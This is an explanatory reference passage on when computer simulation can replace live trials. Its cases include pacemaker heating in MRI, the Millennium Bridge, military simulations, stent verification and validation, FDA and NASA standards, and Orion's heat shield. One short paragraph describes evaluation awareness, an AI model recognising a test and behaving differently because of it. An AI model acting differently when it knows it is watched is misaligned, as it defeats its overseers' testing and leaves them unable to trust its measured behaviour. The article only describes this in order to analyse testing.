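# When simulation can validate a technology in place of trials on people or society

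## What simulation is asked to replace, and the argument that it can

Simulation means running a model of a system or its surroundings, usually on a computer, to learn how the real one would behave. Engineers mostly use it during design, then test the real thing before releasing it to the public. For some technologies that test is missing or comes too late to be useful. Nobody can rehearse a landing on another planet, and a state that has given up nuclear test explosions cannot set off a warhead to see whether it still works. Makers of medical implants, automated vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI) systems also rely partly or almost entirely on simulated results. A regulator or operator then has to decide whether the technology may be used on people when the only evidence on the point that matters comes from a model.

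A pacemaker, for example, sends electrical pulses to the heart through wires called leads. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner exposes the body to radiofrequency energy, which a lead can pick up like an antenna and concentrate at its tip, heating the surrounding tissue. *Safety of MRI in patients with retained cardiac leads* reports measured temperature rises of up to 20°C there. But many patients with these devices need scans. EMBS (2017), the engineering-in-medicine society of the IEEE, cited estimates that 50–75% of patients with a cardiac device could not get an MRI scan, and that 17% of pacemaker patients need one within twelve months of implantation. So when a manufacturer claims that a new lead stays cool enough, someone has to test the claim, preferably without putting a patient at risk of burns.

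### Four ways of finding out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, draws on evidence from animals, laboratory bench tests, computer models and people, according to *Advancing Regulatory Science With Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* (Morrison, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2018). To judge which kinds of evidence can replace others, it helps to sort them by how close they come to real use and by who gets hurt if a test goes badly.

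To simulate the pacemaker, an engineer models its lead inside a body inside a scanner and computes the heat at the lead's tip. A *ground test* is a physical test of a part or a whole system in a laboratory or test facility, away from real use. For the pacemaker, the engineer exposes a real lead to a radiofrequency field on a bench and measures how warm it gets. A *live trial* is use of the real technology under real conditions, with people exposed to the outcome. Medtronic (2011), a pacemaker manufacturer, described a randomised live trial of its Advisa system at centres around the world. By the company's account in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Approves Medtronic’s MRI-Friendly Pacemaker*, 156 patients with the device were scanned under specified conditions and none had MRI-related complications. A *staged release* is a live trial that begins with few users or limited powers and widens as evidence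 accumulates.

In a *societal trial* the subjects are a whole population, usually without individual consent. The opening of the London Millennium Bridge in 2000 was in effect such a trial. The crowd that walked onto the bridge made it sway sideways, and the engineers had to fit extra dampers. Those pedestrians had not agreed to take part in a test, whereas a patient can agree to or refuse a pacemaker.

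### Why anyone would avoid a live trial

Sometimes the trial is impossible. *The ‘Digital Twin’ to enable the vision of precision cardiology* points out that regulators must decide whether to allow the first trial of a new implant in people when there are no human data on it. Sometimes a law or treaty forbids the trial, as with nuclear explosions.

The objection to a trial is often ethical. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) classes the heating of implants in MRI as a question for which a clinical trial would be unethical. Medtronic's trial did put patients into scanners, but it was confirming that scans within set limits went well. To learn how hot a lead can get, an investigator would have to find the worst combination of body, lead path, scanner and position, and then subject someone to it. An ordinary trial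 would be unlikely to include that combination. As EMBS points out, most combinations cause only modest heating, so nearly everyone in a trial of reasonable size will experience modest heating. Finding no complications in 156 patients is still compatible with a true complication rate of almost 2%.

In making the case for virtual humans, EMBS says they can be used to simulate millions of combinations of patient, lead and scanner. The procedure it describes still relies on animal studies to determine whether the energy level chosen from the simulations is safe for tissue. Manufacturers have used such virtual bodies to establish radiofrequency safety in submissions for scores of devices, according to *Creation and application of virtual patient cohorts of heart models*.

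A trial can also be too slow. Medtronic's Micra is a pacemaker small enough to sit entirely inside the heart, where four metal tines hold it in place. Each heartbeat flexes the tines, and a fatigue fracture might take years to appear. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe how the company predicted the fracture rate by combining laboratory data on the metal with 50 million simulations of tines under varying loads. It later confirmed the prediction with imaging of patients in a real trial.

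Finally, the only way to trial a technology may be to deploy it. A footbridge is a mild case, since engineers can recruit a crowd to walk across it before it opens, as they have done elsewhere. No such test is possible for a technology whose effects appear only once a whole population has adopted it.

Cost is the reason people most readily give for replacing trials with simulation, but it may be the least trustworthy one. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council review of how the US military tests weapons, warns that a few extra field runs can yield more information than many model runs and may be worth the money.

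### The terms for judging a model

No model can answer a question as broad as "Is the pacemaker safe?" In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), an FDA webinar on guidance the agency issued in November 2023, the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan asked manufacturers to begin with a narrower question, such as whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst likely loading. The *context of use* is the specific question and decision for which someone will rely on the model's result. The same heating model might be good enough for comparing two lead designs but far from good enough for clearing one of them for patients.

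*Verification* is checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which needs no measurements from the world. *Validation* is checking, by comparison with measurements, that the model represents reality well enough for a stated use. A model's *tested range* is the set of conditions in which someone has made that comparison. *Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters to fit data, and people often mistake it for validation. If an engineer tunes a heating model until it reproduces ten bench measurements, the match shows that the tuning worked, but it is not evidence that the model will predict the eleventh. The National Research Council panel made this complaint about defence models, many of which had a large number of adjustable parameters and very few field tests to fit them to.

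*Model discrepancy* is the error that remains even when the computer has solved the equations exactly and the parameters are the best available, because the model itself is incomplete or wrong.

### The argument for replacing the trial

A live trial matters to a decision because of what it would reveal about the outcome. If a simulation would reveal the same thing, reliably enough for that decision, then the trial adds delay and danger and little else. A simulation can do this if five conditions hold:

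1. *Range.* The conditions of use lie within the range in which someone has checked the model against measurements.
2. *Completeness.* The model includes every part and every interaction that matters to the outcome.
3. *Mechanism.* The modellers know what produces the outcome.
4. *Rarity.* The simulation can find the failures that matter even when they are rare.
5. *Reaction.* The system and the people around it behave the same way in the simulation as they do in use.

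The list and its order are this reference's own, though engineers and regulators deal with much of the same material under other names.

Pacemaker heating during MRI largely meets the conditions for replacing a trial with simulation. The mechanism is electromagnetic, and the models solve Maxwell's equations, which nobody disputes. A second model then converts the absorbed energy into a temperature. The simulation includes the implant, the scanner and a body made of more than 300 tissues, and it can cover rare combinations that a clinical trial would miss. Being observed does not change how tissue heats. The condition that needs most care is whether the model has been checked across the range of cases it is used for. Many patients have an old lead that surgeons abandoned or only partly removed, and *Safety of MRI in patients with retained cardiac leads* describes how little was known about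 heating in these patients. The approved labelling ruled out MRI for them. The same equations apply, but checks on intact leads do not establish that the model is accurate for abandoned or partly removed ones.

The argument fails for the Millennium Bridge on more than one condition. Before 2000, bridge engineers paid little attention to sideways vibration. A walker's sideways push is about a tenth of the downward one, and they assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would have a negligible effect. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that this assumption was wrong because walkers respond to a moving deck. As they keep their balance, they add energy to the sway on average, even if no two of them are in step. If the bridge's own damping is *c*₀ and each walker adds a negative amount *σ*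 on average, then total damping with *N* walkers is *c*₀ + *Nσ*. It reaches zero at *N* = −*c*₀/*σ*, and with any more people on the deck the sway grows. A model with walkers who push but do not respond to the deck has no such threshold.

The mechanism is also still in dispute. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still gives the older explanation, that the crowd fell into step with the bridge. Dampers help under either explanation, so engineers could repair the bridge without an agreed theory. Predicting whether another bridge will be unstable is harder. Belykh and colleagues find that the instability can start over a wide range of natural frequencies, so keeping a bridge's frequency away from walking pace may not be enough to prevent it.

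When an AI system is tested, the system itself may react to the test, as people do. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It depends partly on *environment fidelity*, which is how closely the simulated setting matches the one where the system will be used.

The obvious difficulty with this argument is knowing whether the five conditions hold without running the trial. The National Research Council panel pressed this objection hard. Developers build a simulation from laboratory tests and data on similar systems, before they have much experience of the system in use, so it will often miss failures that appear only in use. The reply is that developers can gather evidence for the conditions piece by piece, from bench tests, animal studies and earlier devices. This works for range and mechanism, which measurement can settle.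 It is much weaker for completeness, because testing the known parts reveals little about any that developers have overlooked.

Meeting all five conditions also does not settle whether to go ahead. A model can estimate the chance of a burn, but people decide whether a scan is worth that risk by weighing the consequences. The FDA, for instance, wants stronger support for a model when it is the only evidence and when a wrong answer could kill. In other fields, the decision falls under a weaker or stronger version of the *precautionary principle*, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify leaving a serious threat unaddressed.

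### Weapons simulations, good and bad

The National Research Council panel briefly compared only a few simulations, of quite different quality, and called its views preliminary. Those views date from 1998, and computers have improved greatly since then, but the problems the panel found were seldom due to a lack of computing power.

One program, RAPTOR, estimated a system's reliability from the reliabilities of its components. The panel thought it would be useful only if operating experience had already supplied good figures for each component and it was reasonable to treat the components as independent. These two conditions are forms of range and completeness. A second simulation fed artificial signals to real hardware from the Javelin, an anti-tank missile, and successfully measured its effectiveness in some specific scenarios. The third, run entirely on a computer, modeled which parts of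 a tank the sensor-fuzed weapon would damage, and the panel doubted that it would be informative. The path of a fast piece of metal through a tank is much harder to model than anything in the other two simulations.

The Air Force had tried to validate that third model against field data, but its test was poor. It checked whether the model had given a high probability of damage to the parts that the weapon damaged, but ignored the parts that survived, so a model that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

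The M1A2 tank gives the cleanest comparison because the Army used three kinds of evaluation to test whether it was better than its predecessor, the M1A1. A computer-only simulation indicated that it was. The field test indicated that it was not, as did a simulation of the type the panel called virtual, which can put a real prototype in front of artificial inputs. The computer-only model's assumptions had let the new tank detect and kill more targets, while immature software was one of the real tank's problems. The virtual simulation got the right result, but its terrain was so crude that units could not use the ground to hide their movements.

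The panel's figures for the Javelin's command launch unit show how far a laboratory result can drift from use:

| Test, in the panel's order | Handling by troops | Mean hours between mission failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability qualification I | None | 63 |
| Reliability qualification II | None | 482 |
| Reliability development growth | None | 189 |
| Preproduction qualification | None | 89 |
| Dirty battlefield | Limited | 78 |
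| Force development | Limited | 50 |
| Initial operational test | Typical | 32 |

The panel linked the fall from 482 hours to 32 to increasingly typical handling by soldiers, but the table supports a weaker claim. Most of the drop, from 482 to 89, came before any soldier had handled the unit, and the first laboratory test gave only 63. Soldiers may account for the remaining drop from 89 to 32, which is nearly threefold. Whatever the cause, a reliability model built on the best laboratory figure would have been wrong by a factor of fifteen.

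US law, as the panel quoted it, did not let a major weapons programme go beyond low-rate production on an assessment based exclusively on modelling, simulation and programme documents. The panel strongly endorsed this rule, but accepted that modelling is clearly feasible for some questions, such as how quickly a crew can unload a cargo plane, where the typical user's actions should not critically affect the answer. When the panel looked for computer-only simulations that had clearly helped to identify a weapon's operational deficiencies, it found few. It could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether the military had rarely tried it and rarely checked the results.

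## How a model is checked: verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers in many fields now check their models in roughly the same order. They first test the program, then compare its results with measurements, then estimate how far off those results could still be.

A stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, is a convenient example. It flexes with every heartbeat, so one of its thin metal struts may eventually crack from fatigue. The stent numbers below are made up, but engineers do use these calculations.

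### Has the computer solved the equations?

A stent model consists of equations for how metal deforms. The computer solves them approximately by dividing the metal into small elements. The program may contain a mistake, or the elements may be too large for an accurate solution. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) treats the search for mistakes in the program as code verification and the search for numerical error as solution verification.

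An engineer looks for mistakes in the program by giving it problems with known answers. If a force of 10 newtons pulls on a straight wire with a cross-section of 0.1 square millimetres and a stiffness of 50 gigapascals, the wire should stretch by 0.2%. Few realistic shapes have such a simple answer, so engineers also choose a solution, substitute it into the equations to find the loads that would produce it, and check that the program recovers the solution from those loads.

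Passing these tests establishes little about the stent. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) pointed out in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a match with an exact solution checks a model only under the conditions where that solution exists. People build numerical models to study conditions where no exact solution exists.

Solution verification partly makes up for this, because the engineer works on the actual problem. She solves the stent model three times, halving the element size each time, and compares the strain amplitude at the worst point. (Strain amplitude is half the difference between the metal's greatest and least stretch during a heartbeat.)

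| Grid | Element size (mm) | Strain amplitude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.04 | 0.252 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.288 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.297 |

The answer is still moving, but by less each time. If *h* is the element size, the error usually shrinks in proportion to some power of it:

*f*(*h*) ≈ *f*₀ + *Ch*ᵖ

Here *f*₀ is the answer that infinitely small elements would give, while *C* and *p* are unknown constants. Three grids give three equations, which is enough to find all the unknowns. Subtracting neighbouring results removes *f*₀, and dividing one difference by the other removes *C*:

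(0.288 − 0.252) / (0.297 − 0.288) = 0.036 / 0.009 = 4 = 2ᵖ

So *p* = 2, and each halving of the elements cuts the error to a quarter. The last halving improved the answer by 0.009, so a third of that amount remains:

*f*₀ ≈ 0.297 + 0.009 / (2² − 1) = 0.300

This method, called Richardson extrapolation, estimates the numerical error on the fine grid at 0.003 percentage points, about 1% of the answer. Engineers commonly multiply the estimate by 1.25 for safety, which makes it about 0.004 percentage points.

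The estimate is only good if the error follows the formula. An engineer can check this by comparing *p* with the method's theoretical value, often 2. A very different value may mean that the code has a bug or that the grids are still too coarse. If the model has a perfectly sharp inner corner, the strain there can keep rising as the elements shrink, in which case *f*₀ does not exist. Refinement also takes much more computation. In three dimensions, halving the element size produces eight times as many elements, so halving it twice, from the coarse grid to the fine one, produces 64 times as many.

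Neither kind of verification would reveal that the engineer had typed in the wrong stiffness. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists such "use error" separately from errors due to the grid or the solver. One of NASA's remedies is to have the program log every input, so that someone can compare the log with what the engineer intended.

Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that verification can achieve a high degree of confidence and that validation is the main obstacle. The stent example supports this view. A few days of computing can reduce the numerical error to 1%, but computing alone cannot show whether the equations describe the metal.

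### Do the equations describe the stent?

Implanting the stent to see whether it breaks would be the live trial the model is supposed to replace, so an engineer checks the model against simpler bench tests. She pulls and bends samples of the metal, then squeezes a single ring of struts, and then tests a whole stent inside a flexible tube that pulses like an artery. At each stage, she compares the model's predictions with her measurements.

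*Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation* (Shaw, Luckring and colleagues) describes this arrangement for aerospace systems, where engineers link each subsystem, assembly and component to physical experiments. A complete system has too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and its conditions are hard to measure well enough for a fair comparison with the model. Errors can also cancel out. If the modelled metal is too stiff and the modelled artery pushes too hard, the model may still match a test of the whole stent, but a test of the metal alone will expose the first error.

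Success at the lower levels does not guarantee that the whole system will work. According to Shaw and colleagues, errors in how a model couples its parts often dominate the total uncertainty at the top of the hierarchy. NASA (2026) gives the example of a telescope in its handbook to the standard. A thermal model predicts temperatures, a structural model uses them to predict how the instrument bends, and an optical model uses the bending to predict the blur in the image. NASA recommends assessing each model and then the linked set.

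Nobody can afford all of these experiments, so modelers have to choose which to run. The nuclear power industry developed a procedure for this in which experts list the physical phenomena that could affect the result and rank them by importance. Its weakness, which Shaw and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experts' knowledge is limited, so they cannot rank a phenomenon that none of them has thought of.

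A good validation experiment also requires more measurements than an ordinary test. A stent maker who only wants to know whether a stent survives can put it in a fatigue machine and wait. To validate a model, the engineer must also measure every input the model needs, including that stent's exact shape and the pressure in the tube. Otherwise she cannot tell whether a mismatch between the model and the experiment comes from the equations or from wrong inputs.

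#### Keeping some data back

The measurements must be ones the engineer has not already used to calibrate the model. A common approach is to split the data, tune the model on one part and test it on the other. Oreskes and colleagues objected that when hydrologists did this, the model usually matched the second part poorly, so they adjusted the parameters again. The second part then became calibration data too, and the model had not passed any test.

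To validate a model, the engineer settles on its final form and writes down its prediction before looking at the measurement. If she changes the model afterwards, she needs new measurements to validate it.

#### How close is close enough?

Suppose a model predicts that a squeezed stent pushes back with 10 newtons of force, and the measured force is 11. NASA's minimum condition for a favourable comparison is that the uncertainty intervals around the two values overlap. If each value is uncertain by 0.3 newtons, the intervals do not overlap and the model fails, but if each is uncertain by 0.6, they overlap and it passes. If a project relied on overlap alone, less precise measurement would therefore make the model more likely to pass. NASA also requires projects to define specific criteria for each comparison, and these largely determine how strict the test is.

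A better criterion bases the acceptable error on the decision the model informs. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* discusses a model of flow through a narrowing channel, which engineers use to predict whether the fluid's shear stress is low enough to avoid damaging red blood cells. The acceptable error depends on how far the predicted stress is from the level that damages cells. An error of 30% hardly matters if the prediction is a tenth of that level, but it could reverse the conclusion if the prediction is nine-tenths of it.

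Shaw and colleagues use "validation" only for measuring how accurate a model is, and treat whether that accuracy is adequate for the intended use as a separate judgement. Many other engineers use the word for both, which is one reason that "the model has been validated" can mean so little.

### How wrong could the answer be?

The numerical error is usually the easiest part of the uncertainty to estimate. The inputs add more uncertainty, because the stent's dimensions vary slightly from one unit to the next and arteries vary much more. NASA distinguishes this inherent variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Measuring more arteries will improve the engineer's estimate of how much they vary, but it won't reduce the variation itself. She can run the model thousands of times with inputs drawn from the plausible range and see how widely the results spread. If each run takes a day,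 she has time for only a few dozen and must estimate the results of the others, which adds some uncertainty.

Model discrepancy is the part of the error that comes from the model itself. The simplest statistical treatment, shown in *Bayesian inference for computer experiments* (Chkrebtii, 2018), leaves it out and treats each observation as the model's output plus random noise. An analyst who uses that equation has to attribute every mismatch to the parameters or the noise. With plenty of data, she can become very confident in parameter values that are wrong because they compensate for the model's own errors.

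Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, added the missing term. In its usual form, their equation is:

*y*(*x*) = *m*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

The observation *y* under conditions *x* equals the model output *m* with its best parameters *θ*, plus the discrepancy *δ*, plus measurement noise *ε*. According to Vaidyanathan, Kennedy and O'Hagan applied this equation in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* to a model that predicts where radioactive material will settle after an accidental release. The model's inputs include wind speed, wind direction and the height of the release. If the model consistently predicts too little material at some distance from the source, *δ* can correct the prediction there.

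Nobody knows the shape of *δ* in advance. The usual assumption is that it varies smoothly, so that nearby conditions have similar discrepancies, and that it averages zero when there is no data to suggest otherwise. Suppose a perfect measurement at one place exceeds the model by 5 units, and the analyst sets the distance over which discrepancies stay similar, ℓ, at 10 kilometres. In a common version of the method, the correction at a distance *r* from that place is:

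5 × exp(−*r*² / 2ℓ²)

The correction falls from 3.0 units at 10 kilometres to less than 0.1 at 30 kilometres, although nothing suggests that the model is more accurate at 30 kilometres. The error bars widen with distance, but only up to a limit that the analyst has assumed or estimated from places with data. If the model gets much worse in new conditions, neither the correction nor the error bars will show it.

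A related problem is that the data cannot always separate *θ* from *δ*. Take a model whose output is simply *θx*. For any number *a*,

*θx* + *δ*(*x*) = (*θ* + *a*)*x* + [*δ*(*x*) − *ax*]

Both versions fit the data equally well, because the analyst can raise the parameter *θ* by *a* and adjust the discrepancy *δ* to compensate. This is harmless for predictions close to the data, where the total stays the same. Far from the data, *δ* drops to zero and the two versions give *θx* and (*θ* + *a*)*x*. With *a* = 0.5, they differ by 5 when *x* is 10 and by 50 when *x* is 100.

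*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) describes the method as unstable for finding parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. The favorable result for prediction concerns what happens as data accumulate, so it gives no assurance about predictions where there are no data. An analyst who knows something about the missing physics can build that knowledge into the discrepancy term, *δ*, and the prediction is then as good as the knowledge. Otherwise, *δ* is a useful correction within the tested range and close to a guess outside it.

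### From evidence to a decision

A regulator still has to decide whether this evidence is enough. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for medical device models. Its main principle, as *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains, is that a model should have credibility in proportion to its risk. Model risk depends on how strongly the model influences the decision, relative to other evidence, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

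*In silico trials* sets out the order of the steps. An engineer who applied them to the stent would proceed like this:

1. *State the question.* The FDA's own example will do: does the device resist fatigue fracture under the worst likely loading? The agency wants the question to be about the real world and not about the model.
2. *State the context of use.* The model will predict the strain in the stent, and laboratory tests will establish how much strain the metal can survive. Together they give a safety factor.
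3. *Assess the model risk.* A broken strut could seriously injure a patient, so the consequence is high. The model's influence is moderate to high, because the fatigue tests supply part of the answer but only the model supplies the strain at the worst point.
4. *Set credibility goals.* For each activity, the engineer lists possible levels of rigour and chooses one to match the risk. In the FDA's example, a bench test might use a single sample, several samples, or enough for a statistically meaningful result. Given the risk here, she chooses the last.
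5. *Do the work and judge the result.* She carries out the verification and validation, checks whether the tests are relevant to the context of use, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

Suppose the metal survives strain amplitudes up to 0.40%. The fine grid gave 0.297%, so the safety factor looks like 0.40 / 0.297, or 1.35. The engineer adds 0.004 percentage points for numerical error and 0.030 for variation in stents and arteries. She adds another 0.024 for model discrepancy, because the model's force was wrong by up to 8% in bench tests of whole stents. If all three raise the strain, the amplitude is 0.355% and the safety factor is 1.13.

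The 8% is the least reliable of these numbers, because her bench test measured the force of the whole stent, while fatigue depends on the strain at one corner of one strut. She is assuming that the model predicts that strain at least as accurately as it predicts the force. V&V 40 calls this a question of applicability. She could support the assumption by measuring strain close up on a larger version of the strut, but repeating the force test would not help.

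A model's influence can differ between questions about the same device. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* suggests that simulation might fully replace bench tests of how well a heart valve lets blood through, but that assessments of clotting and blood damage would combine simulations with experiments.

#### What the FDA added

The FDA's 2023 guidance follows ASME's V&V 40 standard but covers more kinds of evidence. The agency noted that the standard implicitly assumes validation against new, well-controlled bench tests. Manufacturers often have other evidence, such as results from animals or patients, or a comparison between virtual patients and a real population. The FDA recognises eight categories of evidence, including calibration results and evidence that a model is plausible. These two are much weaker than validation, since a model can be plausible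 and fit its calibration data but still predict badly. The agency lists them separately from validation, so a reviewer can see when a manufacturer has little else.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain before they start why the planned evidence would be enough, and suggests that they submit the plan for feedback. This makes it harder to relax the standard after a disappointing result, although a manufacturer that misses its goals may still argue that the results are adequate.

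The guidance does not set the level of credibility a particular submission needs, so whether 1.13 is enough for the stent is a matter of engineering and clinical judgement. It also excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. The law firm Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025) describes a separate FDA draft for AI models that support drug submissions. That draft also starts from risk and context of use.

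#### NASA's scale

NASA developed its standard after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, and the ASME later adapted several of its concepts. The current version dates from March 2024. NASA rates a model's influence from negligible to controlling, and the consequence of a wrong decision from negligible to catastrophic. The two ratings together suggest how closely a project should follow the standard:

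| Model's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | No strong need | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | No strong need | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | No strong need | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | No strong need | No strong need | No strong need | Discretion | Discretion |
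| Negligible | No strong need | No strong need | No strong need | No strong need | Discretion |

NASA then scores the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the data. It warns against combining the scores, so that excellent paperwork cannot make up for poor validation. A model scores 4 for validation if its results match measurements of the real system in its real operating environment across the whole range of use. It can score 3 if the measurements were made in a representative environment, and 2 if they were made on a representative system.

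When a technology cannot have a live trial, the need for evidence about its model is greatest, but the best kind of evidence is unavailable. NASA calls a model's influence "controlling" when there is no information about the real system in its real environment, none about a similar system, and no other model to consult. Such a model cannot score 4 for validation, because that score requires measurements of the real system in its real environment. NASA still allows its use, but requires the people presenting its results to report the scores and the risk to the decision-maker.

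### Can anyone validate a model of the open world?

Oreskes and colleagues think much of this vocabulary is misleading. They take "verify" in its dictionary sense, to prove true, and argue that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system. Proof is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct. A groundwater model is never closed, because it requires values for how easily water moves through the rock everywhere, and hydrologists can measure this in only a few places, often on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks.

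A model that matches the data may still be wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a well will run dry by August, and the well does. The model may be right, or a neighbouring farm may have pumped out the water. Concluding that the model must be right is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Several models may also fit the same data equally well, in which case the data cannot show which is right. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model, though more numerous and more varied observations confirm it better.

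Some of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. Engineers who define it as accuracy for a stated use are not claiming to prove a model true. But Oreskes and colleagues were responding to stronger claims by public bodies such as the US Department of Energy, which defined validation as establishing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, connected such claims to growing pressure on scientists to vouch for models used in policy. Ecologists also disagreed about validation. Rykiel (1996) found some authors who called it essential and others who called it impossible.

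The logical argument also cannot help anyone decide which models to trust, because it applies equally to Maxwell's equations and to a hasty model of an aquifer. The empirical evidence is more useful. Hydrologists had checked the predictions of five groundwater models against what happened years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, even though such models often match past data well. In some cases the modellers had misunderstood the system, and in others conditions had changed in ways they had not expected. Several had calibrated their models on records too short to cover the natural range of conditions. Five models from one field are a small sample, but these are the failures that the conditions of range, completeness and mechanism are meant to detect.

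#### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker offers a different standard in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). She argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than how closely it represents the world overall. A London Underground map gets distances badly wrong, but it is adequate for choosing a line. On this view, the well example is much less persuasive. A water company needs a model of the aquifer that is good enough for deciding how much to pump this year, even if it isn't true, and the company can compare past forecasts with the results.

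Oreskes and colleagues had already encountered a version of this reply in work on Yucca Mountain, the proposed site in Nevada for high-level nuclear waste. Modellers there said their model only had to be adequate for its purpose, which was complying with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also worried that if a model could not meet a performance criterion, someone might relax the criterion until it did.

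Parker's account can handle these complaints, because they are about badly chosen purposes and not about the idea of judging a model by its purpose. It has more difficulty with predictions about unprecedented conditions. The statement "this model is adequate for predicting leakage in five thousand years" is itself a prediction about conditions that nobody has observed. The water company can check adequacy against a record of similar forecasts, but the repository's designers have no such record. Adequacy for purpose makes clear that they have to show that the processes they have measured will continue to operate and that no others will become important, but it does not provide evidence for either claim.

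It helps when the model's purpose is modest. The stent maker does not need the exact strain, only good reason to think that it stays below 0.40%. If she makes every doubtful assumption unfavourable and the answer is still below the limit, a fairly inaccurate model may be adequate. This works only if she knows which direction is unfavourable, and in a complicated system she may not know. More water in a waste repository could corrode the containers faster but also dilute whatever leaks out, so it is not obvious whether assuming more water is cautious.

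#### Trust in the method

In *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010), the philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that scientists often simulate because they have few data, so comparison with data cannot be the whole basis for their trust in a simulation. They also rely on the theory behind the model, their skill in building it, and the track record of the techniques they use.

Some of those techniques are deliberately false. A shock wave is too thin for a practical grid to resolve, so physicists add an artificial viscosity that spreads it over several elements. No real fluid has this viscosity, but the technique has worked in so many simulations that physicists trust it in new ones. Winsberg also doubts that modellers can fully separate verification from validation. They often adjust the equations to suit the computer, and they come to trust the two in combination.

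This explains better than the logical objection why a fatigue calculation for a new stent deserves more trust than a prediction for a new aquifer, because engineers have used such calculations on many metal parts and then seen how long the parts lasted. But that record covers particular materials under particular loads. Its value for a new device depends on whether the new conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, and engineers can misjudge this even with a long record, as they did with the heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule.

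## Staying within the tested range: spacecraft

Engineers who apply old measurements to a new device either *interpolate*, predicting what happens between conditions already measured, or *extrapolate*, predicting what happens beyond them. If a laboratory has measured a material at 1,000 and 2,000 degrees, a prediction for 1,500 degrees is an interpolation and a prediction for 3,000 is an extrapolation.

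A simple case shows how much riskier extrapolation is. Suppose an engineer has exact measurements at *x*₀ and *x*₁, a distance *h* apart, and draws a straight line through them. If *M* is the most sharply that the true curve bends (the largest size of its second derivative), the line's error at any point *x* is at most:

½ *M* |*x* − *x*₀| |*x* − *x*₁|

Halfway between the measurements, this is *Mh*²/8. At a distance *h* past the last measurement it is *Mh*², or 8 times the midpoint value, and at 2*h* it is 3*Mh*², or 24 times. Even these figures assume that the curve bends no more sharply outside the measured range than inside it. If the material melts at 2,500 degrees, we can't tell that from the measurements at 1,000 and 2,000.

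A real system also has to stay within the tested range on many conditions at once. If a flight has a 90% chance of staying within range on each of ten independent conditions, its chance of staying within range on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Spacecraft are close to the best case for simulation. Gravity and motion follow laws that physicists have tested for centuries. Engineers are predicting the behaviour of one vehicle that they built, on a path they chose, and the vehicle does not behave differently when it is watched. When the Orion capsule returned from the Moon in April 2026, it reached the atmosphere at about 25,000 miles per hour, within one mile per hour of the predicted speed (NASA, 2026). On Orion's previous flight, however, pieces of its heat shield broke off in a way that NASA's models and ground tests had not predicted.

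### Orion's heat shield

The Orion capsule carries astronauts in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Its heat shield, a dish 16.5 feet (5 metres) across, covers the blunt end, which enters the atmosphere first. The shield's outer layer is Avcoat, which *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes as an epoxy resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. As the resin heats up, it breaks down into gas and a layer of char. The gas carries away much of the heat as it escapes through the char, which gradually wears off.

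The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but technicians put it into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, which they filled one at a time. NASA flew an Orion capsule with a honeycomb shield in 2014 and then switched to 186 large blocks, which were easier to make and inspect. The honeycomb's seams had also cracked during manufacture and the material had cured unevenly, NASA told CNN (Wattles, 2026, *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*). The new shield had the same ingredients, but its different structure affected how easily gas could get out, so the decades of evidence about Avcoat were less relevant than they seemed.

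The heat shield blocks first flew back from the Moon on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), by NASA's Office of Inspector General, reports that char cracked and came off in fragments at more than 100 places. According to *Spacecraft heat shield study in the DIII-D tokamak* (2026), this process, called spallation, can remove material too fast and change the vehicle's shape enough to affect its stability. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe. The Office of Inspector General was less reassured, because the fragments could have damaged a parachute.

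#### Why the ground tests missed it

The Artemis I capsule returned by a *skip entry*. It dipped into the atmosphere, used its lift to rise out again, and then made its final descent. A skip entry lets a capsule fly farther after it first reaches the atmosphere and land more precisely. NASA had simulated the skip in ground tests before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than the heat shield then experienced.

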